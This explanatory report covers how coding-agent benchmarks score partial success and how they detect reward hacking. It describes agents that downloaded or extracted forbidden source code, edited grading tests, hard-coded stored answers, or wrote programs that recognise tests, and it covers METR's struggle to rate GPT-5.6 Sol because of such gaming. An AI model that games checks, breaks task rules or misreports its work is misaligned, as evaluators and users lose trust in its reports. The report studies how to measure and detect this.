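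A single bug can change either average a lot. OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.5 translated tokei, which counts lines of code, into 3,241 lines of Go. The program's counts were off by one line, and this error alone caused 96% of the tests to fail. The same agent's version of charcoal-cli, a tool for managing code changes, passed only 0.5% of its tests because a syntax error stopped it from starting. OpenCode with GPT-5.2 passed 99.5% on both projects. If fixing the two bugs had raised OpenCode with Claude to 99.5% on both as well, its average would have risen from 42.0% to 51.3%, above Claude Code's.

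### Tests from a working program

In ProgramBench, published in May 2026, the agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It may run the original any number of times but can't read its executable file. The 200 programs range from small terminal tools to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

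Few of these projects had enough tests of the finished program, so Yang and colleagues used an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write them:

1. The agent studies the program, its source code, its documentation and any existing tests.
2. It runs commands on the original program and turns the results into tests. It also adopts existing tests that check the program from the outside.
3. It measures which lines of the source code the tests run, and writes more tests for the rest.
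4. An automatic checker flags weak tests, and the agent revises them. Examples are tests that check only the exit code, accept either of two answers, or search the output for fewer than 15 characters.
5. The researchers discard any test that the original doesn't pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes.

Repeatedly searching for untested lines greatly increased the number of tests. A single request for a full suite produced an average of 28 tests per program, while the final suites have a median of 770 tests and a total of 248,853. About a fifth of these come from the projects' existing tests.

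The checker in step 4 reduced the share of tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7%, and step 5 removed the tests it still passed. The stricter tests lowered the pass rates of four strong models by 20 to 30 points without changing their order. Some weak tests seem to remain, since the DuckDB test searches for the three-character string "Bob".

The generated suites ran an average of 79.7% of the lines in a sample of 100 projects, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own suites. The developers' suites ran slightly more on twelve projects with dedicated tests of the whole program, 66.1% against 62.2%. These figures don't measure how many wrong programs the suites would catch.

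The original program serves as both the reference solution and the specification. An agent can find any expected result by running the same command, which avoids the problem that SWE-bench's tests had with unstated function names. Yang and colleagues also found no tests that used undocumented options. But the agent that wrote the tests had read the source code, which the agent being tested can't see, so it has to guess which commands are worth trying. Reproducing any consistent bug in the original program also becomes part of the task. Yang and colleagues accept this because they found it too subjective to separate important behaviour from accidents of the implementation.

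### The first scores and the latest ones

None of the nine models in the original evaluation solved a single task. Their other scores did differ:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |
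| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 36.6% |
| GPT 5 mini | 0% | 0% | 15.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 leads under the 95% threshold, and Opus 4.6 leads on the average pass rate. The difference between 3.0% and 2.5% is one task, and each model had only one attempt per task, so these results don't show which model is better.

GPT-5.5 solved a task within a week of the paper's date. Lieret's *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (2026) reported on 12 May that the model had done so at two levels of reasoning effort, once in C and once in Python. The task was cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters, according to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*. On 13 May, Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 as the leader, with 0.5% of the tasks solved (one task) and 13.5% in the 95% category. Newer models such as Claude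 Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have come out since, so this ranking may no longer hold.

The tests don't measure speed, memory use or code quality. Among the solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median solution had 3 files and 1,173 lines of code, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines for the originals. Missing features and more compact languages may explain some of the difference in length. Yang and colleagues report function counts for four models, which wrote only 10–29% as many functions as the original developers and made them longer on average. A program with a high pass rate might therefore still be hard to maintain.

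### A forced change of language

Models could choose any language, and half the time they chose the language of the original. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues required a different language so that a model could not simply reproduce source code it had seen in training.

The pass rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell noticeably, those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2% each, and the others hardly changed. Python's share of all solutions rose from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at choosing the best language for a task, so the rule sometimes pushed them towards a language they do better in.

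The GPT result is hard to explain this way. GPT 5.4 already wrote 79% of its solutions in Python when free to choose, and none of the original programs is mainly in Python, so the rule could have forced a change in at most 21% of its solutions. If the 4.2% means percentage points, those solutions would have had to improve by about 20 points on average. Chance variation between single runs probably accounts for part of the gain.

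The drop for the Claude models has at least two possible explanations. These models prefer Rust and Go, like many of the original developers, so the rule may have prevented them from reusing memorized code. It may also have moved them to languages they write less well or that suit the task less. To separate these explanations, researchers could use programs too new to be in the training data and assign several languages to each one.

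### Checking for cheating

ProgramBench blocks internet access because copied source code would pass every test. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the project a program came from and downloaded its code. Yang and colleagues first tried allowing access and detecting cheating afterwards. They told four models that looking up the source code was forbidden, then had nine language-model judges from three companies read the record of each attempt. An attempt counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

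By this count, GPT 5 mini cheated on 1% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36%. GPT 5 mini's low rate may partly reflect how little it did. In the main evaluation, it averaged 15 steps per task, compared with 475 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

For the other three models, the judges were not unanimous on 40–57% of the tasks. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.57 over all the tasks. Many disagreements were about actions that the rules didn't clearly cover. On the handlr task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the locally stored source code of libraries the program uses. Five judges called this cheating, and four did not because the files were not part of handlr itself.

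Yang and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably detect cheating, so they removed the opportunity for it. They blocked internet access, made the original program unreadable, and had the grader delete every copy of it before running the tests, so that a wrapper would have nothing to call. This is more reliable than instructing a model not to cheat, but it doesn't prevent the model from remembering public source code.

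### Many tests passed, few tasks solved

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) provides better evidence on the value of a partial pass, because some agents solve some of its tasks. It contains 100 large changes to 29 systems, such as CPython, the standard version of Python, and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. For each task, the agent receives a proposal in which a project's developers describe a new feature and its general design. On average, the proposal has 5,000 words, the system has 2.4 million lines of code, and the human solution changes about 5,500 lines.

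Peng and colleagues use fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, like SWE-bench, and report progress at three levels:

- the share of all fail-to-pass tests that the agent passes;
- the share of proposal sections it completes, where a section counts only if all its fail-to-pass tests pass;
- the share of tasks it resolves by passing every test on both lists.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the fail-to-pass tests, completed 26.3% of the sections and resolved 14% of the tasks. On the 25 Python tasks, it passed 78.5% of the tests but resolved only 8 tasks (32.0%). On the seven C and C++ tasks, it passed 59.4% of the tests and resolved none of the tasks.

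Part of this gap arises because the first score is the share of tests passed and the last is the share of tasks solved, so tasks with many tests have more influence on the first. If one task has 180 tests and nine others have 2 each, an agent that solves only the large task passes at least 180 of the 198 tests (about 91%) but solves 10% of the tasks.

Agents with similar pass rates can differ greatly in what they finish. Three of the agents in the next table used the Codex software. The fourth used OpenCode and received a list of files and a description of the required functions, both taken from the human solution.

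| Agent | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Sections completed | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Kimi K3 | 32.9% | 8.8% | 2% |
| Codex, GLM-5.2 | 32.0% | 4.8% | 1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.6% | 13.6% | 3% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with extra guidance | 31.6% | 17.7% | 17% |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed the fewest tests of the three Codex agents but completed the most sections. DeepSeek with the extra guidance passed about as many tests as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but resolved 17 tasks, while Kimi K3 resolved 2 and GLM-5.2 resolved 1. An agent with a pass rate near 32% may therefore have finished many small tasks or left almost every task incomplete.

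A partial score should treat pass-to-pass tests differently from fail-to-pass tests, because an empty patch passes every pass-to-pass test. None of the 28 agents passed more than 81.1% of them, because some changes broke existing features and some attempts ended before the agent submitted anything. If a benchmark gave credit for both kinds of test together, an empty patch could score higher than a serious attempt. It makes more sense to count only the fail-to-pass tests as progress and use the pass-to-pass tests as a condition or a penalty.

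A partial score also depends on the quality of the suite. Peng and colleagues wrote 1,688 deliberately wrong solutions, and the projects' original fail-to-pass tests rejected only 61% of them. After the team added 754 tests, the suites rejected 96%.

### When one failure matters

Supporters of all-or-nothing scoring can argue that users need the whole program to work. If a compression program damages one file in a thousand, nobody should trust it with a backup, even though it would pass 99.9% of tests that each compress one file. Yang and colleagues use the share of solved tasks as their main score because, they argue, a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and the pass rate doesn't reliably measure how much of a program works.

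The argument is weaker when the failed test covers something minor. According to BestHub, Claude Opus 4.7's program for the cmatrix task failed 19 tests because of two small bugs, one of which made colour names case-sensitive. Under all-or-nothing scoring, this program gets the same zero as one that doesn't start.

Test pass rates are useful for comparing models when none of them finishes a task. At ProgramBench's launch, the share of solved tasks could not distinguish Claude Opus 4.7 from GPT 5 mini, but their average pass rates were 51.2% and 15.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a test case average on APPS in 2021 for the same reason. A difference this large is good evidence about which model is stronger on the benchmark, but it doesn't show how close either is to a usable program.

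### The length of the suite

All-or-nothing scoring also becomes stricter as a suite gets longer. If a program passes each of n tests with probability p, and the results are independent, it passes the whole suite with probability

$$P(\text{all pass})=p^n$$

ProgramBench's suites range from 224 to 14,645 tests. In the table, p is 0.999. The third column assumes that tests form groups of about ten that always pass or fail together, and that the groups are independent of one another. The last column gives the number of failures that a 95% threshold allows.

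| Tests | All pass, independent tests | All pass, groups of ten | Failures allowed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 80% | 98% | 11 |
| 770 | 46% | 93% | 38 |
| 14,645 | 1 in 2.3 million | 23% | 732 |

The program is equally likely to pass each test in every row, yet its chance of passing all of them falls from 80% to almost zero. Some of this drop is fair if the longer suite is for a larger program, because there is more to get right. But the chance would also fall if someone wrote more tests for the same features.

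Real tests are not independent, because many of them run the same code. The two bugs in cmatrix caused 19 failures, and the counting error in tokei made almost the entire suite fail. Some tasks are also much easier than others. LoLBench averages 22 fail-to-pass tests per task. If Claude Code with Opus 5 had passed each of 22 tests independently with probability 0.785, its pass rate on the Python tasks, it would have passed all of them on 0.5% of tasks, but it resolved 32%.

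Unless test failures are independent, the average pass rate gives only a range for the chance of a full pass. With 770 tests and a 0.1% chance of failure on each, the chance that all of them pass can be anywhere from 23% (1 − 770 × 0.001), if no two tests ever fail together, to 99.9%, if all the tests pass or fail together. Independence gives 46%, which is only one point in that range, so the calculation can't replace counting how many programs pass every test.

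### Thresholds, weights and features

Benchmarks can choose a rule between the pass rate and all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose two programs search a collection of notes and save changes to it, and the suite has 100 tests:

| Feature | Tests | Program A passes | Program B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line options | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Search | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| Saving | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Program A never saves anything. Program B saves correctly but makes occasional mistakes elsewhere. Neither program passes all the tests, and the other rules give these scores:

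| Rule | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 90% | 95% |
| At least 95% of tests | fails | passes |
| Average of the three features' pass rates | 66.7% | 96.1% |
| Weighted average, with saving worth half | 50% | 97.1% |
| Features completed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

A threshold is simple and allows minor faults, but it doesn't account for which tests failed. If only 10 of 1,000 tests check saving, a program that never saves could still pass 99%. A program also gets no credit for passing 94.9% of tests but full credit for passing 95.0%. Longer suites make the result depend less on luck. If a program passes each test independently with probability 0.94, it has about a 30% chance of reaching 95% on 224 tests and almost no chance on 14,645.

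Weights can make an essential feature count for more, but someone has to choose them. Peng and colleagues had a language model assign each proposal section a weight, from 1.0 for the main behaviour of a feature down to 0.2 for supporting work such as documentation. They used these weights to select suitable tasks, not to score agents. A benchmark could also use them for scoring, but small changes in the weights could then reorder agents with similar results, so it would need to publish the weights and test how much they affect the results.

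Grouping tests by feature prevents 60 tests of command-line options from outweighing 10 tests of saving. It also limits the effect of a bug that breaks many tests of one feature, but it doesn't help with a bug like the one in tokei, which would cause failures in nearly every group. A strict rule for each feature brings back the problem of suite length on a smaller scale, because a feature with 60 tests is harder to complete than one with 10. In the example, this rule even ranks program A first, though B is surely better for a user, because mistakes in a few options matter less than losing every change.

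For a benchmark of whole programs, the share of solved tasks is the best main score once models can solve a fair number of them. Until then, the average of the features' pass rates is more informative than the pass rate over all the tests, provided the features are sensible and essential ones have a separate minimum pass rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page gives the share of tests passed for each model and task, so other researchers can try a different threshold. To group the results by feature, they would also need the result of every test and the feature it covers.

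## 2026: passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

A model that sees some of the grading tests may write a program that passes those and fails the hidden ones. The model may be gaming the tests, which many researchers call reward hacking, or the program may just have an ordinary bug. Several benchmarks from late 2025 and 2026 are meant to measure gaming, and they differ in how well they distinguish it from ordinary bugs.

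### Tests that contradict the task

If no honest program can pass a suite, a pass reveals gaming. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such suites for 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task has two versions:

- The one-off version changes a single expected result. One problem asks how many numbers in a range have certain properties. The right answer for one of the ranges is 2, but the changed test requires 3.
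- The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so a function that always gives the same answer to the same input can't pass both.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept a changed suite only if it rejected both the human fix and an empty patch. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

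The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests. Their instructions were to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote programs that recognised a test or interfered with the comparison of results.

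Small changes to the set-up had large effects on how often models passed the impossible suites:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (conflicting LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| An option to stop and call a human (conflicting SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same option | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one (conflicting SWE-bench) | average | 33% | 38% |

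The loosest instructions told the model to pass all the tests, which an agent could reasonably read as permission to fit its program to them. Allowing several submissions also raised the average score on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, so feedback helped agents solve tasks honestly as well as game the tests. Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to nearly zero but lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided this loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write programs that recognised the tests.

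Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, notes that ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when no honest solution exists. The 76% therefore doesn't estimate how many passes on an ordinary benchmark come from gaming. Thaman's benchmark measures how often agents take a shortcut when they could have solved the task honestly.

### Hidden tests and model judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also used tasks that a model can mostly solve honestly. It gave 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems to three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each problem came in a folder with the visible tests and a script to run them. A random 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, stayed hidden.

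Nine of the problems are ambiguous, because their tests reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules. Codex hard-coded answers in 44% of cases on these problems, compared with 0.7% on the other 145. Unfair tests can therefore encourage gaming as well as reject correct programs.

Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Gabor and colleagues read them and found these causes:

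| Cause | Fair problems | Ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 2 | 5 |
| A heuristic that works only for some inputs | 3 | 0 |
| An honest program that was too slow or missed a special case | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 |

On fair problems, only two of the nine programs were clear cases of gaming. A failed hidden test was a reason to read the program, but not proof of gaming.

Hidden tests also missed some heuristic solutions, such as programs that work out small cases and print a fixed answer for large ones. Of the 30 that Claude Code wrote for fair problems, 24 failed a visible test, 3 failed only a hidden test and 3 passed every test. The random split between visible and hidden tests probably contributed, since a pattern in the visible tests is likely to appear in the hidden ones too.

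Gabor and colleagues got better results from model judges, which read the problem and the finished program. On fair problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program and missed none of the known cases. But people reviewed only 27 programs, nearly all flagged by a judge or an automatic check, so nobody knows how many cases every method missed.

ImpossibleBench is a harder test for judges, because every pass is a known case of cheating. Claude models used as judges detected 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one SWE-bench case, an agent justified behaviour that contradicted the task as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted this explanation. Judges seem reliable for short contest programs, but they cannot replace hidden tests for larger programs.

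### Telling models to ignore the tests

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, tested whether telling a model not to use the tests could cancel the advantage of seeing them. They gave five models, all small by current standards, 148 hard Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each prompt included none, about half or all of a task's tests, and some prompts also forbade the model to use the tests to write its code. They graded every program with the full suite.

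| Tests in the prompt | No ban: Phi-4 | With ban: Phi-4 | No ban: average of five models | With ban: average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | – | 21.1% | – |
| Half | 42.6% | 39.9% | 36.4% | 35.3% |
| All | 54.7% | 56.8% | 45.9% | 47.1% |

The ban changed the programs but hardly changed the success rate. With half the tests, it reduced the average gain in pass@1 from 15.3 points to 14.2. With all the tests, the average was slightly higher with the ban. Phi-4's code with half the tests differed from its code without tests by an average of 39 added or removed lines, but by only 16 with the ban.

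Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that models exploit the tests despite the ban. They are probably right, but exploiting a test is not always gaming. They note that BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise than its task descriptions. One task asks for data from "a given URL or local file", and its tests supply local files as addresses that begin with `file://`. Without the tests, every model expected an ordinary file path. The tests showed which form to support, which a developer would otherwise learn by asking the user.

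The condition in which models saw half the tests supports this explanation. Programs also had to pass the unseen half, so a table of answers to the visible tests would have failed. The visible tests must therefore have helped models write code that also worked on unseen ones. A few programs broke because they contained pieces copied from the tests, but the most common change Ben Sghaier and colleagues found was a better fit to the behaviour the tests required.

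### Thirty systems and two kinds of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) deliberately makes its visible and hidden test suites different, instead of splitting one suite at random. It has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification, starter code and the visible suite. It writes the program, runs the visible tests and revises the code over many steps.

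Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. The visible tests for a database, for example, check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query. On average, a task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. A reference solution passes both suites, which shows that they are compatible.

Zhao and colleagues subtract a program's hidden score from its visible score and call the difference the reward hacking gap. If V is the share of the visible tests that the program passes and H is the share of the hidden tests, then

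$$\text{gap}=V-H$$

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 points.

The agents were Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode with several models. An outer search program called them repeatedly, usually to improve an earlier version. Two of the three search methods used the score on the visible tests to choose which version to keep.

Average visible scores were near-perfect for every model, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden score was about 43 to 48 points below its visible score, depending on the search method. Weaker models had larger gaps.

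The gap also tended to grow with task size. Its 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. That amounts to about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest (27 × log₁₀(110,000/1,500)). However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Even that fifth may not be due to size. All the tasks of 25,000 lines or more are in C or Go, while seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines are in Python. The large and small tasks also involve different kinds of software. To isolate the effect of size, Zhao and colleagues could have set smaller and larger versions of the same system in the same language.

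### More search and more visible tests

More time to revise did not reliably close the gap, which stayed above zero throughout the search. The largest gaps often grew. *SpecBench* includes as an appendix an earlier study by the same team, which found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up or improve existing programs over 100 steps.

That study used 43 tasks from KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, and 10 optimisation problems from ALE-Bench. On KernelBench, the agent saw how much faster its code ran in isolation, while the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained with it. On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on a few test inputs, and the hidden score covered the full set. Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't, which happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench results and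 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with visible improvement exceeded the share with real improvement by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

The KernelBench rule can misclassify honest work. Suppose the agent doubles the speed of code that takes up 1% of the training time. Training becomes only about 0.5% faster, which random variation in the measurement could easily hide. If the measured training speed doesn't rise, the rule counts this real improvement as reward hacking.

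Asking agents to review their own work for gaming after every improvement in the visible score lowered the rate of gaming from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

Zhao and colleagues also tried making SpecBench's visible suite more like the hidden one by adding tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on an SQL database task, rose by 25 points on a C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The database result is imprecise because that task's hidden suite has only 11 tests, each worth about 9 points. The improvement amounts to roughly three more passes.

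Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' abilities. The database agent could combine the features once a test required it, but the compiler agent struggled to meet more requirements at once. If they are right, extra visible tests help only when an agent can fix the problems they reveal.

### Stored answers, isolated features and invalid programs

Individual programs show how different the causes of a gap can be:

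| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Codex wrote one that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results for them, but could not compile anything else. This is clear gaming, though the search method contributed to it. The search had already found a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but selected the one with stored results because it scored higher on the visible tests.

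The agent had written separate code for each feature of the database, and these pieces did not share the information they needed. Each feature worked in its own visible test, but when a query joined employees with departments and grouped the result by a column from the departments table, the grouping code had no record of that column. The database had no stored answers, and Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests here.

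Claude's C Compiler comes from a separate project at Anthropic. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote it in about two weeks for just under $20,000. It can compile the Linux kernel and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture tests, a collection of demanding C programs. Carlini warns that the agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

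In Zhao and colleagues' evaluation, Claude's C Compiler failed about 50 of 299 hidden tests. Most of the failures were among 61 tests that contain invalid C, such as a function call with too many arguments or a variable declared twice. A compiler should reject these programs, but this one accepted many of them. The torture tests contain only valid programs, so a compiler can pass them all without checking for such mistakes.

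The 14.5-point gap depends on which hidden tests count. The compiler passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine features, so without the 61 error tests the gap would be close to zero. But 150 of the hidden tests come from the torture suite, which Carlini's agents had used during development, so they were not really hidden in this case. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 99 of the other 149 (66%), and the gap on those is about 31 points.

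Zhao and colleagues treat this case as evidence that reward hacking also occurs under continuous human supervision. But according to Carlini, the agents worked "without active human intervention", although he designed the tests and fixed problems in the set-up.

### Is the gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues say that any positive gap reflects gaming, because the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification. This use of the term is defensible. In the formal definition they follow, reward hacking occurs when a measured score improves without a matching improvement in the real goal, whatever the agent intended. Either way, a report of 100% on the visible tests also misleads the user about a database that fails most combined queries.

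But their own results fit a broader explanation better. When they read the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more missed special cases and features that didn't work together. The effect of model strength also points away from deliberate gaming. On ImpossibleBench, where models can pass only by gaming the tests, stronger models generally passed more often, although newer Claude models passed less often than an older one. On SpecBench, weaker models have larger gaps, as you would expect if they were less able to build a complete system.

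A gap can also arise without any gaming, because the hidden tests are harder. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and errors in different features are independent. If each visible test uses one feature and each hidden test uses five, the program passes 95% of the visible tests and 77% of the hidden ones (0.95⁵), a gap of 18 points.

A small gap doesn't prove quality either. A compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero, and Zhao and colleagues report such compilers among their runs. The genuine compiler in the table has a smaller gap than Claude's C Compiler but is far less useful. A benchmark should therefore report the hidden score first and use the gap only to show how misleading the visible score can be. "Visible–hidden gap" is a better name than "reward hacking gap", because reward hacking may not be the cause.

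### Evidence that would separate the causes

Dividing the hidden suite by type would separate the three failures above. The first row of this table uses a kind of test that SpecBench's design largely leaves out:

| Hidden tests | Stored answers | Isolated features | No check for invalid input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, new inputs | fail | pass | pass |
| Several features, valid input | fail | fail | pass |
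| Invalid input that should cause an error | fail | uncertain | fail |

If a program passes the visible tests of a feature but fails new tests of the same feature, its code for that feature is too narrow, and someone should check it for stored answers. If it also passes the new tests and fails only the tests that combine features, stored answers are an unlikely cause.

A second experiment would give the agent the combined tests that it failed. Success would suggest that it had lacked information, and repeated failure would suggest that it lacked the ability. SpecBench's richer visible suites already do something similar, but the final grade must use a different set of combined tests, because the agent could fit its program to the ones it has seen.

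A control group without visible tests would also help, because a model can't game tests it never sees. The description-only group in Liang and colleagues' security experiment gives a rough baseline for failures without gaming, at 5.6% of the programs that passed the visible tests. The higher rate among programs written with the tests in view may be partly due to gaming but doesn't prove it.

Direct evidence of gaming has to come from the agent's actions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to plant shortcuts in a task so that software can record whether an agent uses them. This method clearly shows whether an agent used a planted shortcut, but it doesn't detect other gaming. Records of an agent's work cover more kinds of gaming but are harder to interpret, and ProgramBench's judges disagreed about them.

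### Three estimates for one model

How evaluators treat gaming can change a model's published score more than most grading choices in this report. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

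METR detected more gaming by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It counted an attempt as gaming if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task prohibited. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of gamed attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
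| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A few gamed attempts can make a large difference. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four gamed passes. Its success rate is 30% if the gamed attempts count as failures, 50% if they are left out and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so how the gamed attempts are counted determines whether these tasks are too long for the model.

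Leaving out the gamed attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

Counting gamed attempts as failures is the best rule for a user who needs an honest solution. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. METR could check this by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

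METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so the 270-hour figure isn't good evidence of a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### How a hidden suite wears out

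METR's evaluation also shows how hidden tests can be exposed during a single task. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about them. Better isolation can prevent this, but legitimate scores also reveal information. An agent that receives its score on the hidden suite after every submission can keep the changes that raise it, so the hidden suite guides its work just as a visible suite does. The agent learns less if it sees only pass or fail instead of the number of tests passed, or if it is allowed fewer submissions.

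Reusing a hidden suite causes a similar problem even if no agent sees the results. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of an agent that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 50%, and grades each on 100 independent hidden tests. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. If the team publishes only that score, it will overstate the agent's success rate by about 9 points on average. A second hidden suite, used only on the chosen version, would give an unbiased result.

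If developers read the hidden tests that an agent failed and then adjust its instructions or add similar cases to the visible suite, its hidden score rises, but those tests no longer measure how well it handles cases nobody prepared it for. This is how the torture tests stopped being useful as hidden tests for Claude's C Compiler. They still check whether the compiler works on the programs they contain, but its high score on them did not reveal that it accepts invalid programs.

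Zhao and colleagues have released SpecBench for others to use, so its hidden tests could end up in the training data of later models, which may then memorize them. Benchmark maintainers can slow this by keeping their final tests private and replacing them regularly. Scores from the old and new tests are comparable only if both suites are equally hard, and running a few older models on both would help measure any difference in difficulty.
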